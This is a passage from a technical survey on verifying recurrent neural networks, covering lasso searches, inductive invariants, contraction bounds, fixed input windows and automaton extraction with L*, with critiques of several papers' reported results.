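At five steps, the recursive encoding is about 100 times faster than unrolling, and the combined method is about 160 times faster. In Hosseini and colleagues' figures, adding interval bounds speeds up the recursive encoding by a factor of about four at ten steps and less than two at five, although they describe the gain as about an order of magnitude at the longer horizons. Interval bounds alone settled only seven of the 30 queries, all within the first three steps.

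The combined method also takes 11 times as long when the horizon doubles from five steps to ten. In a 2023 interview with SAIL, a research group at Imperial College London, Hosseini gave a moon rover as an example of a vehicle that needs memory, and said that verification did not yet scale to systems that complex.

They also tested two nested formulas on a task in which two or four agents have to cover a set of landmarks. The formulas were "eventually always at a landmark" and "always eventually at a landmark", with the same time limit on both operators. In the printed results, the first holds and the second fails. This is impossible, because an agent that arrives within t steps and stays for t more is at a landmark at some point in every window covered by the second formula. The formulas are probably swapped, since the text introduces the two properties in the opposite order. If so, the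 first agent keeps returning to a landmark but does not stay there. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

### Refuting "eventually" with a loop

A finite run that reaches a forbidden state refutes "always", but one that misses the goal does not refute "eventually", since a pendulum that has not swung up in 20 steps might still do so at the next. Checking a limited number of steps can prove "eventually" if every run reaches the goal within those steps. Runs may reach it at different steps, so the solver looks for a single run that misses the goal at every step checked.

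To refute an "eventually" claim, Hosseini and colleagues look for a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal. If both the environment and the hidden state are exactly the same as before, the system can repeat the loop forever. Researchers call such a run a lasso because it is a path that leads into a loop. The search needs exact constraints because an over-approximation could contain a loop that the real system cannot follow.

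The pseudocode for this search does not quite implement the idea. It computes the set of states that runs can reach at each step without meeting the goal, and reports a lasso when the sets for two different steps overlap. But one run may reach the shared state at the first of these steps and a different run at the second. Suppose a system starts anywhere between 0 and 2 and adds 1 at every step, and the goal is to reach 10. Its possible states are 0 to 2 at the start and 1 to 3 one step later. These ranges overlap, so the algorithm would report that some run never reaches 10, although every run does.

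Hosseini and colleagues correctly define a lasso in their text as a single run that visits the same state twice. Adding this requirement to the recursive encoding, as an equation between the variables for the two steps, would fix the encoding. If their program follows the pseudocode rather than this definition, its refutations of "eventually" properties are unreliable.

Even a correct search can miss true refutations. For example, a system that starts at 1 and halves its state at every step never reaches −1, but it also never repeats a state. An invariant solves this case easily, because the state is always positive and so cannot be −1.

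### Two ways to build an invariant

To prove that an agent always stays safe, Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 method uses the safety condition itself as the candidate invariant. It computes a set meant to contain every action the controller might take while the environment is in a safe state, then checks whether any of these actions could lead out of the safe region. If none could, the system is safe forever.

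This check often fails for safe systems. Suppose the condition is that a cart stays within one metre of the centre. A cart at the edge and moving outwards will leave this range at the next step, whatever the controller does. A good controller never lets the cart reach the edge at that speed, but the condition doesn't restrict speed. The algorithm then returns "False", which means only that it found no proof.

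Hosseini and colleagues' 2025 algorithm instead builds an invariant from the system's behaviour, using two methods at once. The first computes the reachable set step by step and collects the states from every step. If a step adds no new states, no later step can add any either. The collection is then the smallest possible invariant, which they call the minimal invariant. In the network above, the stored value starts at 0 and is still 0 after one step, so the search can stop there. With interval bounds it would never stop, because the range grows at every step.

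The second way starts with every state in the state space, safe or not, and computes the set of states the system could reach from any of them after one step, then after two steps, and so on. Provided the system can't leave the state space, each of these sets lies inside the previous one. Once a set contains only safe states, every run is safe from that step onwards. The algorithm checks the earlier steps separately, starting from the actual initial states. The pseudocode doesn't check the initial states themselves, but that check is easy to add. Hosseini and colleagues call the result a maximal invariant.

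The memory unit that halves its old value shows why both are useful. The property is again that its output stays below 10 for inputs between −3 and 3. Suppose the state space runs from 0 to 100.

| Steps | Highest state when starting from 0 | Highest state when starting anywhere from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 53 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 17.75 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 11.875 |
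| 5 | 5.8125 | 8.9375 |

The middle column rises forever without reaching 6, so the search for a minimal invariant never finishes. The right-hand column falls below 10 after five steps, which proves the property for all time.

The second search works here because the effect of the unit's starting state gradually fades, which for some networks follows from the weights alone. The search fails for the running total in the toy network, where that effect never fades. A total of 100 can rise to 103 in one step, and so leave the range from 0 to 100.

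Checking that a step adds nothing new is also harder to do exactly than checking that the outer set is safe. The safety check takes one ordinary query, which searches for a run of a given length that ends in an unsafe state. The other check requires showing that each state in the latest set can be reached by some earlier sequence of events. A single mixed-integer programme cannot directly express this, because it searches for one solution, and finding a state that fails the check means ruling out all earlier sequences.

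The table shows which answers each method can give for the two main kinds of property. Any of the methods may also answer "unknown".

| Method | Prove "always" | Refute "always" | Prove "eventually" | Refute "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a limited number of steps | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lasso search | No | No | No | Yes |
| Invariants | Yes | No | No | Yes |

An invariant refutes an "eventually" property by proving that the system always avoids the goal. The algorithm that searches for invariants can also refute an "always" property, because it checks the reachable states for violations during the search. However, if it uses interval bounds, it has to return "unknown" whenever it finds a violation.

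### Balancing a pole forever

Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant search on Cart Pole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged to it. They tried to prove that the pole always stays within a given angle and the cart within one unit of the centre. They trained three controllers and limited the search to nine steps and 10,000 seconds.

| Recurrent units | 4.5 degrees | 6 degrees | 9 degrees | 18 degrees |
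|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Refuted, 2.7 s | Refuted, 2.3 s | Refuted, 2.0 s | Refuted, 2.3 s |
| 32 | Proved, 41.3 s | Timed out | 7,571.2 s, no invariant reported | Timed out |
| 16 + 16 | Proved, 9.8 s | Proved, 5.3 s | Proved, 9.3 s | Proved, 11.7 s |

The main success is the two-layer controller, which has a proof covering all future time at each of the four limits. Hosseini and colleagues say their experiments are the first to verify unbounded properties of this kind.

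However, the results for the 32-unit controller are inconsistent. A pole that always stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 6, 9 and 18, so the 4.5-degree proof covers all four limits. The table marks that proof as a minimal invariant, found at the third step. Because a minimal invariant depends only on the system and its initial states, the search should have succeeded at the third step for every limit, in roughly the same time. Instead, the 9-degree search ended at the eighth step without an invariant. According to the pseudocode, a search that finds no invariant stops before the ninth step only if it finds a violation, which would contradict the 4.5-degree proof.

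The proofs for the two-layer controller are also hard to reconcile with the algorithm. Three of them use maximal invariants found at the first step, when the pseudocode tests whether every state in the state space is safe. But the stated space includes angles of up to 24 degrees and cart positions of up to 4.8. Testing the set one step later would not resolve this, because a cart at 4.8 cannot get back to within 1 of the centre in a single step.

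The refutations raise a similar question. For the 16-unit controller, the search reports violations of the three looser limits after one step, even though the pole starts upright and the cart at the centre. A step in standard Cart Pole lasts 0.02 seconds, so the pole would already have to be turning at 900 degrees per second to pass 18 degrees in one step. A longer time step or a coarse approximation of the physics might explain these early violations. The search reports a violation of the tightest limit, 4.5 degrees, only at the second step, although any state that breaks the 18-degree limit also breaks this one.

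The printed formula limits the angle in only one direction, so a pole that fell the other way would still satisfy that part. This may be a misprint, since the Lunar Lander formula limits the angle in both directions.

None of this affects the theory, but the Cart Pole proofs are weak evidence that the program finds safe invariants for real controllers. Someone would need to rerun the proofs with the code to settle whether it does.

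The "eventually" property was slower to check. Hosseini and colleagues tested three controllers on a pendulum that has to swing up from an uncertain starting position, with four definitions of "upright" and a search limit of 20 steps. Interval bounds alone settled none of the 12 queries. The queries for the controller with 20 units took between 36 minutes and almost two hours. For the controller with two layers of ten units, three of the four queries timed out. The smallest controller, with ten units, performed worst. Any refutations here depend on whether the program searches for real lassos or only for overlapping sets.

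### From the model to the real physics

The equations for a swinging pole contain sines and cosines, which linear constraints cannot express. Hosseini and colleagues replace them with piecewise-linear approximations, which they say can be made as precise as desired. The assumption of linearity, which they call insignificant, matters a great deal for a proof that covers unlimited time, because a small error at each step can add up.

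Suppose a controller holds a pole at exactly 0 in the approximate model, so the next state always equals the current one. The condition "the angle is 0" is then an inductive invariant of the model. If the real pole drifts by 0.0001 radians per step, the invariant does not hold for it, and the pole passes a limit of 0.05 radians after about 500 steps. If the controller instead halved any deviation at each step, the same drift would never add up to more than 0.0002 radians.

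The error depends on how far the system moves. For example, replacing sin θ with θ gives an error of at most about 0.00008 within 4.5 degrees of upright, but about 0.005 at 18 degrees. Dividing the curve into more straight pieces reduces the error, but each extra piece makes the constraints harder to solve.

Hosseini and colleagues' framework already allows a sound proof. It lets the environment's next state be any member of a set, so the model can include every state within a distance e of the approximate one. If e is at least as large as the approximation error wherever the invariant applies, every real step is also a possible step in the model. Any invariant of the model then holds for the real equations too. However, this makes the sets of possible states larger, which can prevent the search from finding an invariant.

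Hosseini and colleagues give no bound on the approximation error, so their proofs apply to the piecewise-linear models and not to the original simulators. A counterexample to an "always" property is easier to transfer to the simulators, because replaying the run shows whether the pole falls. Replaying a run cannot confirm a counterexample to an "eventually" property, because the event could still happen after the replay ends.

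## Contracting networks and the finite window that can replace them

The search that starts from every possible state proved the halving unit safe because the effect of the unit's starting state gradually fades. In networks called contracting, this effect fades whatever inputs they receive, and their weights alone can be enough to prove it. Contraction gives one bound on the hidden state that holds for sequences of any length. It also limits how long an input can keep affecting the state, so a feed-forward network that reads a fixed number of recent inputs can replace the recurrent one.

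### One bound for every length

Write φ(h, x) for the new state that a network computes from an old state h and an input x. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a network stable if there is a factor λ below 1 such that, for all states h and h′ and every input x,

‖φ(h, x) − φ(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖

The double bars give the length of a vector, which for a single number is its absolute value. If two copies of the network start in different states and read the same inputs, the distance between their states therefore shrinks by at least this factor at every step.

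The toy network is not contracting. From the states 1 and 2, an input of 3 leads to 4 and 5, which are still 1 apart. In the halving unit, where the recurrent weight is 0.5 instead of 1, the same input leads to 3.5 and 4, which are 0.5 apart. The weight halves the difference between any two states and the ReLU never increases it, so this unit contracts with λ = 0.5.

Now let B be the largest state the network can reach in one step from zero. Any state differs from zero by its own length, so

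‖h_t‖ ≤ ‖φ(h_{t−1}, x_t) − φ(0, x_t)‖ + ‖φ(0, x_t)‖ ≤ λ‖h_{t−1}‖ + B

Starting from zero, the state is at most B after one step, B + λB after two, and B + λB + λ²B after three. These sums never exceed B/(1 − λ). This bound is an inductive invariant, because λ·B/(1 − λ) + B equals B/(1 − λ).

For the halving unit with inputs between −3 and 3, B is 3, so the formula gives the familiar bound of 6. The output therefore never reaches 16, however long the sequence.

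A similar calculation proves local robustness. Suppose two runs start in the same state and their inputs differ by at most δ at every step. If changing an input by δ moves the next state by at most Lδ, their states never differ by more than Lδ/(1 − λ). For the halving unit and a tolerance of 0.1, this bound is 0.2. The bound holds around any input sequence, including one that changes at every step. Snapshot queries work poorly on such sequences.

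### The last 66 inputs

Suppose a second copy of the network ignores everything before the last k inputs. It starts from zero k steps ago and then reads the same inputs as the original. When it starts, the original's state is at most B/(1 − λ) away from zero, and each shared step shrinks this gap by the factor λ. If h_t^k is the copy's state at step t, then

‖h_t − h_t^k‖ ≤ λ^k · B/(1 − λ)

For λ = 0.9, B = 1 and an allowed error of 0.01, the condition is 10 × 0.9^k ≤ 0.01. The smallest k that satisfies it is 66. The window becomes much longer as λ approaches 1:

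| Contraction factor λ | Bound on the state (B = 1) | Window for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 |

The copy's state depends on only 66 inputs, so it is the output of a feed-forward network that a verifier can check. The proof needs a margin for the copy's error of up to 0.01. If the output is the state itself and must stay below 16, the verifier has to show that the copy stays below 15.99. If the output layer can enlarge a difference between states by a factor of L, the margin has to be 0.01L. Runs of up to 66 steps start from zero anyway, so checking the output after each step of the window covers them too, and the guarantee then holds for runs of any length.

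This window is a fixed-size unrolling. It contains 66 copies of the recurrent layer, so a network with 16 hidden units becomes one with 1,056 ReLUs, which could be too many for an exact verifier. The advantage over ordinary unrolling is that the number of copies depends on λ, B and the allowed error rather than on the horizon.

The extra work pays off when the constant bound is too loose. Take two units with inputs between −1 and 1:

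a_t = ReLU(x_t)

b_t = ReLU(0.9a_{t−1})

Here λ = 0.9 and B = 1, so the constant bound allows a state of length 10. A snapshot query that uses only this bound cannot rule out b = 9, but b never exceeds 0.9, and the 66-step window proves that it stays below 0.92.

For contracting ReLU networks, windows also avoid most of the undecidability described in the previous section. If the property is false, some finite run violates it, and checking longer and longer windows eventually finds that run. If the property holds with some margin, a long enough window proves it. The search can go on forever only when the property holds with no margin. For example, no window can prove that the halving unit stays below 6, because its state gets arbitrarily close to 6. The network that stores a string of digits in one hidden unit is not contracting, because its update 10h + c multiplies the difference between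 any two states by ten.

All of this assumes that the inputs come from a fixed range. A controller's outputs affect its later inputs, so a contracting controller and its environment can still form a loop that does not contract.

### What Miller and Hardt found

Miller and Hardt were studying why feed-forward models so often replace recurrent ones successfully in translation, speech synthesis and language modelling, not how to verify networks. They argue that a stable recurrent network uses no more context than a feed-forward network with a long enough window.

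Their window formula above applies to a trained network. They also prove that if the full network and its truncated copy start with the same weights, and gradient descent trains both for N steps, a long enough window keeps the two networks' predictions within a chosen ε of each other. Distant inputs barely affect the gradient, so the two sets of weights separate slowly. The proof requires the network to remain contracting throughout training and the step size to shrink in proportion to 1/t.

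The required window grows with the logarithm of N^β, where β is of the order of 1/(1 − λ)³. For λ = 0.9, β is about 1,000. If all the theorem's unspecified constants were 1, 10,000 training steps would require a window of almost 90,000 inputs. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence of how the two kinds of training are related than as a guide to choosing a window.

Miller and Hardt trained unconstrained networks on four tasks, then retrained them with a step after each update that forced the weights back into the stable range. They tuned the training settings only for the unconstrained versions.

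| Task and measure | Plain network, unconstrained | Plain network, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in flight queries (F1, higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words (perplexity, lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters (bits per character, lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

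Plain recurrent networks perform almost as well when they are constrained to be stable. For LSTM language models, Miller and Hardt describe the gap between stable and unconstrained versions as small, but stability raises perplexity by 18%, and in character-level modelling the stable LSTM loses its whole advantage over the plain network. Their stability condition for LSTMs is very strict. If the forget gate can reach 0.9, for example, the absolute values of the weights in each row of that gate's recurrent matrix must sum to less than 0.01. A weaker condition might close some of the gap.

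They also argue that the unconstrained LSTMs are effectively stable on real text. Using inputs from the data, they searched for pairs of states that stay as far apart as possible, and found that even these moved closer together over about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words. This supports their explanation of why feed-forward models do well, but it is not enough for a safety proof, because the search may have missed a worse pair of states and an adversarial input need not resemble the data.

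A stable network therefore cannot learn to use information from far outside its window. When a stable network performs as well as an unconstrained one, either the task does not need long memory or the unconstrained network has not learned it. Miller and Hardt conjecture that feed-forward networks can always approximate recurrent networks trained in practice. Their four tasks are weak evidence for "always", since none was designed to require long memory.

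Exponential forgetting may not be necessary. In a report that NeurIPS published, a reviewer of *Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps by Temporal Convolutional Nets* (2019) notes that the paper's theorem on approximately finite memory does not need such strong contraction.

### Stability and generalisation from data

Contraction also helps with statistical generalisation. Many standard generalisation bounds assume independent examples, but each moment in a single long recording depends on the ones before it. Eringis, Leth and colleagues (2023), in *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Dynamical Systems Including Stable RNNs*, prove a bound without this assumption. It limits the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average error on its training data and its expected error on new data from the same source.

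Their bound requires stability conditions, which for recurrent networks become conditions on the weights. It also depends on the largest value the data can take and on a mixing coefficient, which measures how strongly distant parts of the series depend on each other. Without stability, one unusual early input could affect every later prediction, so a long recording would give little more information than a short one.

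The generalisation bound limits average error, so it can hold for a network that fails badly on a few rare sequences. The bound B/(1 − λ) also holds for those sequences, but it doesn't show whether the network's predictions are correct.

### Proving contraction or building it in

For a plain network with ReLU or tanh units, the simplest test uses the spectral norm of the recurrent weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If it is below 1, the network is contracting. However, many contracting networks fail this test. Consider the following pair of units, where x_t and y_t are the inputs:

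a_t = ReLU(0.5a_{t−1} + 2b_{t−1} + x_t)

b_t = ReLU(0.5b_{t−1} + y_t)

The spectral norm is about 2.1, and a difference of 1 in b can become a difference of 2 in a. But differences in b decay, and the differences they cause in a then decay too. If differences in b count ten times as much as differences in a, the total difference after each step is at most 0.61 times its previous value.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) allow for this in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* with a slightly broader definition, which only requires the difference after t steps to be at most Kα^t times the initial difference, for some constant K and some α below 1. In the example, K is 10, which lengthens the necessary window by up to five steps.

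To find a suitable weighting automatically, a solver searches for a matrix P that makes the weighted squared distance ΔᵀPΔ between two runs always decrease. This requires only that the activation function's slope lie between 0 and 1. The condition is a linear matrix inequality, which standard solvers can handle for a network of moderate size, but enforcing it throughout the training of a large network is much harder.

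Revay and colleagues avoid the solver by building contraction into the network. For a single ReLU unit, one could write the recurrent weight as tanh(θ), which always lies between −1 and 1, and train θ instead. They apply the same idea to whole networks. They take an unrestricted matrix X, form the matrix XᵀX + εI, which is always positive definite, and compute the network's weights from the blocks of that matrix. Every choice of X gives a contracting network, so ordinary gradient descent works without further checks.

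Recurrent equilibrium networks contain a layer whose units can depend on one another within the same time step, which makes them more flexible than earlier contracting designs. A similar construction also guarantees that, for a chosen γ, a change to the input sequence changes the output sequence by at most γ times as much. Both changes are measured over the whole sequence, and the bound holds for sequences of every length.

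The tests used vibration measurements from an F16 fighter jet and models with about 118,000 parameters. The results below are for the version without loops inside the layer.

| Guaranteed limit γ | Highest sensitivity found by search | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None chosen | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The strictest limit on sensitivity nearly doubles the error. Without a chosen limit, the network is still contracting and has an error of about 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the same group's earlier robust recurrent network. It also slightly outperforms an LSTM. On this task, contraction did not reduce accuracy, but enforcing low sensitivity did. The task may suit contracting models well because vibrations in an aircraft's structure die away by themselves.

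Later work has made the conditions less restrictive or easier to use. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) joins small contracting networks into a larger one and trains only the connections between them, which are constrained so that the whole network stays contracting. For a class of continuous-time networks, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) gives a formula that generates exactly the weight matrices that pass a particular contraction test. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives sharp matrix conditions for discrete-time networks as well. *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks* (2026) fixes some of the matrices before training so that the model always contracts.

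### Constant bounds for GRUs and LSTMs

A GRU's state stays between −1 and 1 even if the network does not contract. *Recurrent Neural Network-based Internal Model Control design for stable nonlinear systems* (2021) states the same result for several stacked GRU layers under any input.

A recurrent network's state can stay bounded and still depend on its starting value indefinitely. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) points out that two copies of a standard GRU, started from different states and given the same inputs, may never converge, and replaces the GRU's update with one designed to contract. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* keeps the standard GRU and gives conditions on its weights that make the effect of the starting state fade. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) calls these conditions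 conservative because they rely on worst-case norms. The effect of the starting state may therefore also fade in a GRU that doesn't meet them.

An LSTM keeps part of its memory in a cell that can grow:

c_t = i_t·z_t + f_t·c_{t−1}

The gates i_t and f_t lie between 0 and 1, and z_t lies between −1 and 1. When all three are close to 1, the cell gains almost 1 at every step, like a counter. Miller and Hardt prove that if the forget gate f_t never exceeds some F below 1, the cell stays between −1/(1 − F) and 1/(1 − F). Such an F exists whenever the weights and inputs are bounded, but the bound can be very large. If the input to the forget gate's sigmoid can be as high as a, the bound is 1 + e^a, which is about 149 for a = 5 and 22,000 for a = 10. The LSTM's other stored value, the hidden output, always stays between −1 and 1.

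These boxes are of little use for proofs when the output relies heavily on memory. Suppose 100 GRU units each contribute to the difference between two scores with weight 0.1 or −0.1. If every state can take any value from −1 to 1, memory alone can shift the difference by 10 in either direction. The box is more useful if the allowed inputs keep the gates from passing on much of the old state, because most of each new state then comes from the current input.

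A smaller box may also be invariant. For example, suppose the value entering a GRU unit's tanh is at most 0.5ρ + 0.5 in size whenever the unit's state is at most ρ in size. With ρ = 0.69, a unit that starts between −0.69 and 0.69 stays there, because tanh(0.845) is about 0.688. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* uses a family of invariant sets for LSTMs, numbered from k = 0. Its stability condition for k ≥ 1 is weaker than an earlier published condition, which corresponds to k = 0.

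In *LSTM Neural Networks*, Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019) give a condition under which an LSTM's possible outputs form a bounded set, then use sampling to check whether those outputs are safe. Bounded outputs can still be unacceptable, and a constant box is often most useful as the starting set for a tighter analysis.

### A network that has to remember one bit

The main objection to contraction is that it rules out permanent memory. Suppose a network must remember whether a switch was on or off at the first step. Two runs with different first inputs and identical later ones must stay distinguishable, but contraction brings their states together. With λ = 0.9 and B = 1, the states start at most 20 apart, and after 200 further steps they are less than 0.00000002 apart. An output layer with weights of ordinary size cannot reliably separate them. A better proof technique cannot remove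 this forgetting, because it follows from the same inequality as the guarantee.

This limitation affects real tasks. In *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, Lambrechts, De Geeter and Vecoven (2021) found that networks learn tasks that require long-term memory only once they have additional stable equilibria, states to which the network returns after a small disturbance. Most of the standard networks they studied start training with just one. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore give the networks several before training, which greatly improves learning but sometimes reduces precision. Their finding also counts against Miller and Hardt's conjecture for such tasks.

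One reply is to require contraction only within certain regions. The following unit can hold a bit:

h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t)

Near h = 0 with no input, the unit roughly doubles any difference between two states, so it is not contracting everywhere. But if the state is between 0.8 and 1 and the input is between −0.2 and 0.2, the value entering the tanh is at least 1.4, so the new state is at least 0.88 and stays in the region. Within this region, differences shrink by a factor of at most 0.44. By symmetry, the same holds between −1 and −0.8. The unit therefore remembers which region it is in for as long as the inputs stay small. An input of −4 moves it from the positive region to the negative one in one step, and an input of 4 moves it back.

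*Collective stability of networks of winner-take-all circuits* (2011) describes the use of contraction analysis to guarantee that a system with several stable states converges rapidly to one of them.

La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, turn a related idea into matrix inequalities for control systems in which a recurrent network models a physical process and a controller reads the network's state. Their global condition cannot hold if the controller includes an integrator, which keeps a running total of past error, much like the toy network. Their regional conditions instead give an ellipsoid of states that the system never leaves and from which it always returns to equilibrium.

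In a test on a model of a process that controls the acidity of a solution, the global condition could not be satisfied, but both regional ones could. One regional condition gave a larger ellipsoid but ran into numerical problems with more than three network states, while the other still worked with 50. The result concerns return to a single equilibrium, which is weaker than contraction under arbitrary inputs. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to a regional form of stability that compares pairs of runs and allows for disturbances.

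Regional stability makes permanent memory possible, but a fixed window of recent inputs no longer determines the state, because the input that last switched the bit may lie arbitrarily far back. A proof needs a separate invariant region for each stored value, as well as limits on the inputs that can arrive while the network is holding that value. Ten independent bits could require 1,024 regions. For the one-bit unit, an input of −0.2 at every step leaves the memory intact, but a single input of −2 takes a state of 0.8 to about −0.38, which is outside both invariant regions.

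## Checking a finite automaton in place of the network

The unit that remembers one bit has two regions of hidden states, and while it holds the bit, only the region the state is in matters. A whole network can behave like this when its inputs are symbols from a finite alphabet, such as letters or button presses. Its hidden state may take infinitely many values, but only a few distinctions between them affect its answers. A deterministic finite automaton keeps only these distinctions. It has a finite set of states, a rule that gives the next state for each current state and symbol, and a list of accepting states. It accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole string.

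Checking a property of a finite automaton is easy because a program can visit every state, and the loops between states cover strings of every length. Several groups therefore extract an automaton from a trained network and check the automaton instead. The result applies to the network only to the extent that the automaton behaves like it.

### Learning an automaton from queries

Most of this work uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query returns whether the target accepts a given string. An equivalence query returns whether a proposed automaton matches the target and, if it doesn't, a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton classifies wrongly. If a finite automaton can match the target exactly, L* finds the smallest one.

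Suppose a developer trains a network to accept strings with an even number of 1s, and training produces the toy network, which keeps a running total h_t of its inputs, with a new output layer:

y_t = ReLU(h_t − 1) + ReLU(1 − h_t)

The network accepts a string if the last y is at least 0.5. The hidden state counts the 1s, so y is 1 for strings with no 1s, 0 for strings with one and 1 for strings with two, as intended. But y is 2 for strings with three 1s, so the network accepts those too. It accepts every string except those with exactly one 1.

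L* starts with membership queries for the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts the first two and rejects the third, so the automaton needs at least two states. Two more queries show that the network rejects 10 and accepts 11. So far, adding a 0 has never changed the answer and adding a 1 has always reversed it. L* therefore proposes the two-state automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s, which would be correct if the network had learned the task.

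Here, the equivalence query should return a counterexample such as 111, which the network accepts and the automaton rejects. The automaton treats 11 like the empty string, but one more 1 separates them, since the network accepts 111 and rejects 1. L* adds this test to its table:

| String | Accepted? | Accepted after another 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Yes | No |
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 11 | Yes | Yes |

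The three rows differ, so the next automaton has three states: one for no 1s, one for a single 1, and one for two or more. It matches the network exactly, even though the network's hidden state can grow without limit.

Answering a membership query only requires running the network, but equivalence queries are harder. Bollig's notes cover the emptiness problem, which is to decide whether a recurrent network accepts any input. This problem is undecidable. An exact equivalence test would solve it by comparing the network with an automaton that rejects every input, so no such test can exist for recurrent networks in general. Extraction methods therefore need a substitute for the equivalence query, and the choice of substitute determines what they can guarantee.

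### Using the hidden state to find disagreements

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses the network's hidden states to search for counterexamples. The method divides the space of hidden states into cells, treats each cell as a state of a second, rougher automaton, and then explores this automaton side by side with the one from L*.

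A conflict arises when two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the L* automaton. In the example, this happens if one cell contains the hidden states 0 and 1, which the network reaches after the empty string and after 1. The L* automaton accepts one of these strings and rejects the other, so the method runs the network on both. If the network disagreed with the automaton on either, that string would be a counterexample. Here they agree, so the cell is too large, and a small classifier splits it in two. (In general, the method first adds an ending to both strings that separates the two automaton states.)

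Every counterexample is therefore real. After a coarser first division, each split adds only one cell. An older method cuts each hidden dimension into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per dimension, 50 hidden values give 2^50 cells. When Weiss and colleagues tried this method, it did not produce a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

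Their own method worked well on networks that had learned simple languages. It recovered the correct automaton from a GRU network in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages. They also trained GRU and LSTM networks on 54 randomly generated languages, and in 36 cases the method recovered exactly the intended language within 30 seconds. A larger hidden state did not necessarily make the automaton larger. Three GRU networks with 500 hidden values per layer each gave a ten-state automaton that agreed with the network on about 99.9% of random strings of 1,000 symbols.

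Balanced brackets are harder, because no finite automaton can handle every depth of nesting. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,600 strings each, and both reached 100% training accuracy. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the automaton that L* built. Within 400 seconds, the extracted automata handled eight levels when the counterexamples came from searching the hidden states, but only two or three when they came from random strings. One counterexample for the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted.

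Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method soon found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no such mistakes in 400 seconds. But the method could not extract a useful automaton. The last one it produced had 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training strings.

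The search is good at finding errors, but finding none proves little because, as Weiss and colleagues point out, the two automata can agree with each other without matching the network. In one LSTM experiment, the method stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

### How many random strings are enough

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, took a different approach and learned automata that are probably approximately correct. Random strings take the place of the exact equivalence query, and the number of strings determines the guarantee. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the number for the i-th equivalence test as

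(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

ε is the largest acceptable probability that the network and the automaton disagree on a random string, and δ is the acceptable risk that the procedure approves an automaton whose probability of disagreement exceeds ε. For ε = δ = 0.01, the first test needs 530 strings and the tenth needs 1,154.

If the true error is above ε, each random string fails to reveal it with probability below 1 − ε, so m strings all fail with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With the number of strings above, this comes to δ/2^i. A procedure that keeps proposing automata has many chances to accept a bad one by luck, but the term i·ln 2 halves the bound on that risk at each new attempt, so the bounds δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on never add up to more than δ.

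The calculation does not involve the size or design of the network. Some networks accept languages that no finite automaton can match, and L* might then run forever, so Mayr and colleagues limit the number of states. If the procedure reaches the limit before passing a test, the error bound increases by an amount that depends on how many test strings exposed a disagreement. For a network trained on two kinds of brackets, they asked for an error of 0.00005 and got an average bound of 0.16.

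The guarantee also depends on how the procedure draws its strings. A common method adds random symbols one at a time and stops with a fixed probability p before each new one. With p = 0.1, strings have nine symbols on average, and the probability that a string has at least n symbols is 0.9^n, which is 0.0097 for n = 44. A surrogate with an error below 0.01 could therefore disagree with the network on every string of 44 or more symbols. If they disagreed on every string of 100 or more symbols and no others, the surrogate would still pass the first test about 98.6% of the time, because the 530 strings would probably include none that long.

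Lowering p makes long strings more common, but under any fixed distribution, strings beyond some length still have a total probability below ε. The same is true of any rare kind of string, whatever its length, such as deeply nested brackets or an input chosen by an attacker. The automaton gives an answer for strings of every length, but the evidence that the network would give the same answer comes almost entirely from lengths common in the sample.

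### Learning only the violations

Extracting an accurate automaton for the whole network can be wasteful if the aim is to check one property. Mayr and colleagues instead run L* on the set of violations, the strings that the network accepts but the property forbids. Each membership query runs the network and checks the property, so the property can be anything a program can test on a string, including a grammar for nested brackets or the output of another network.

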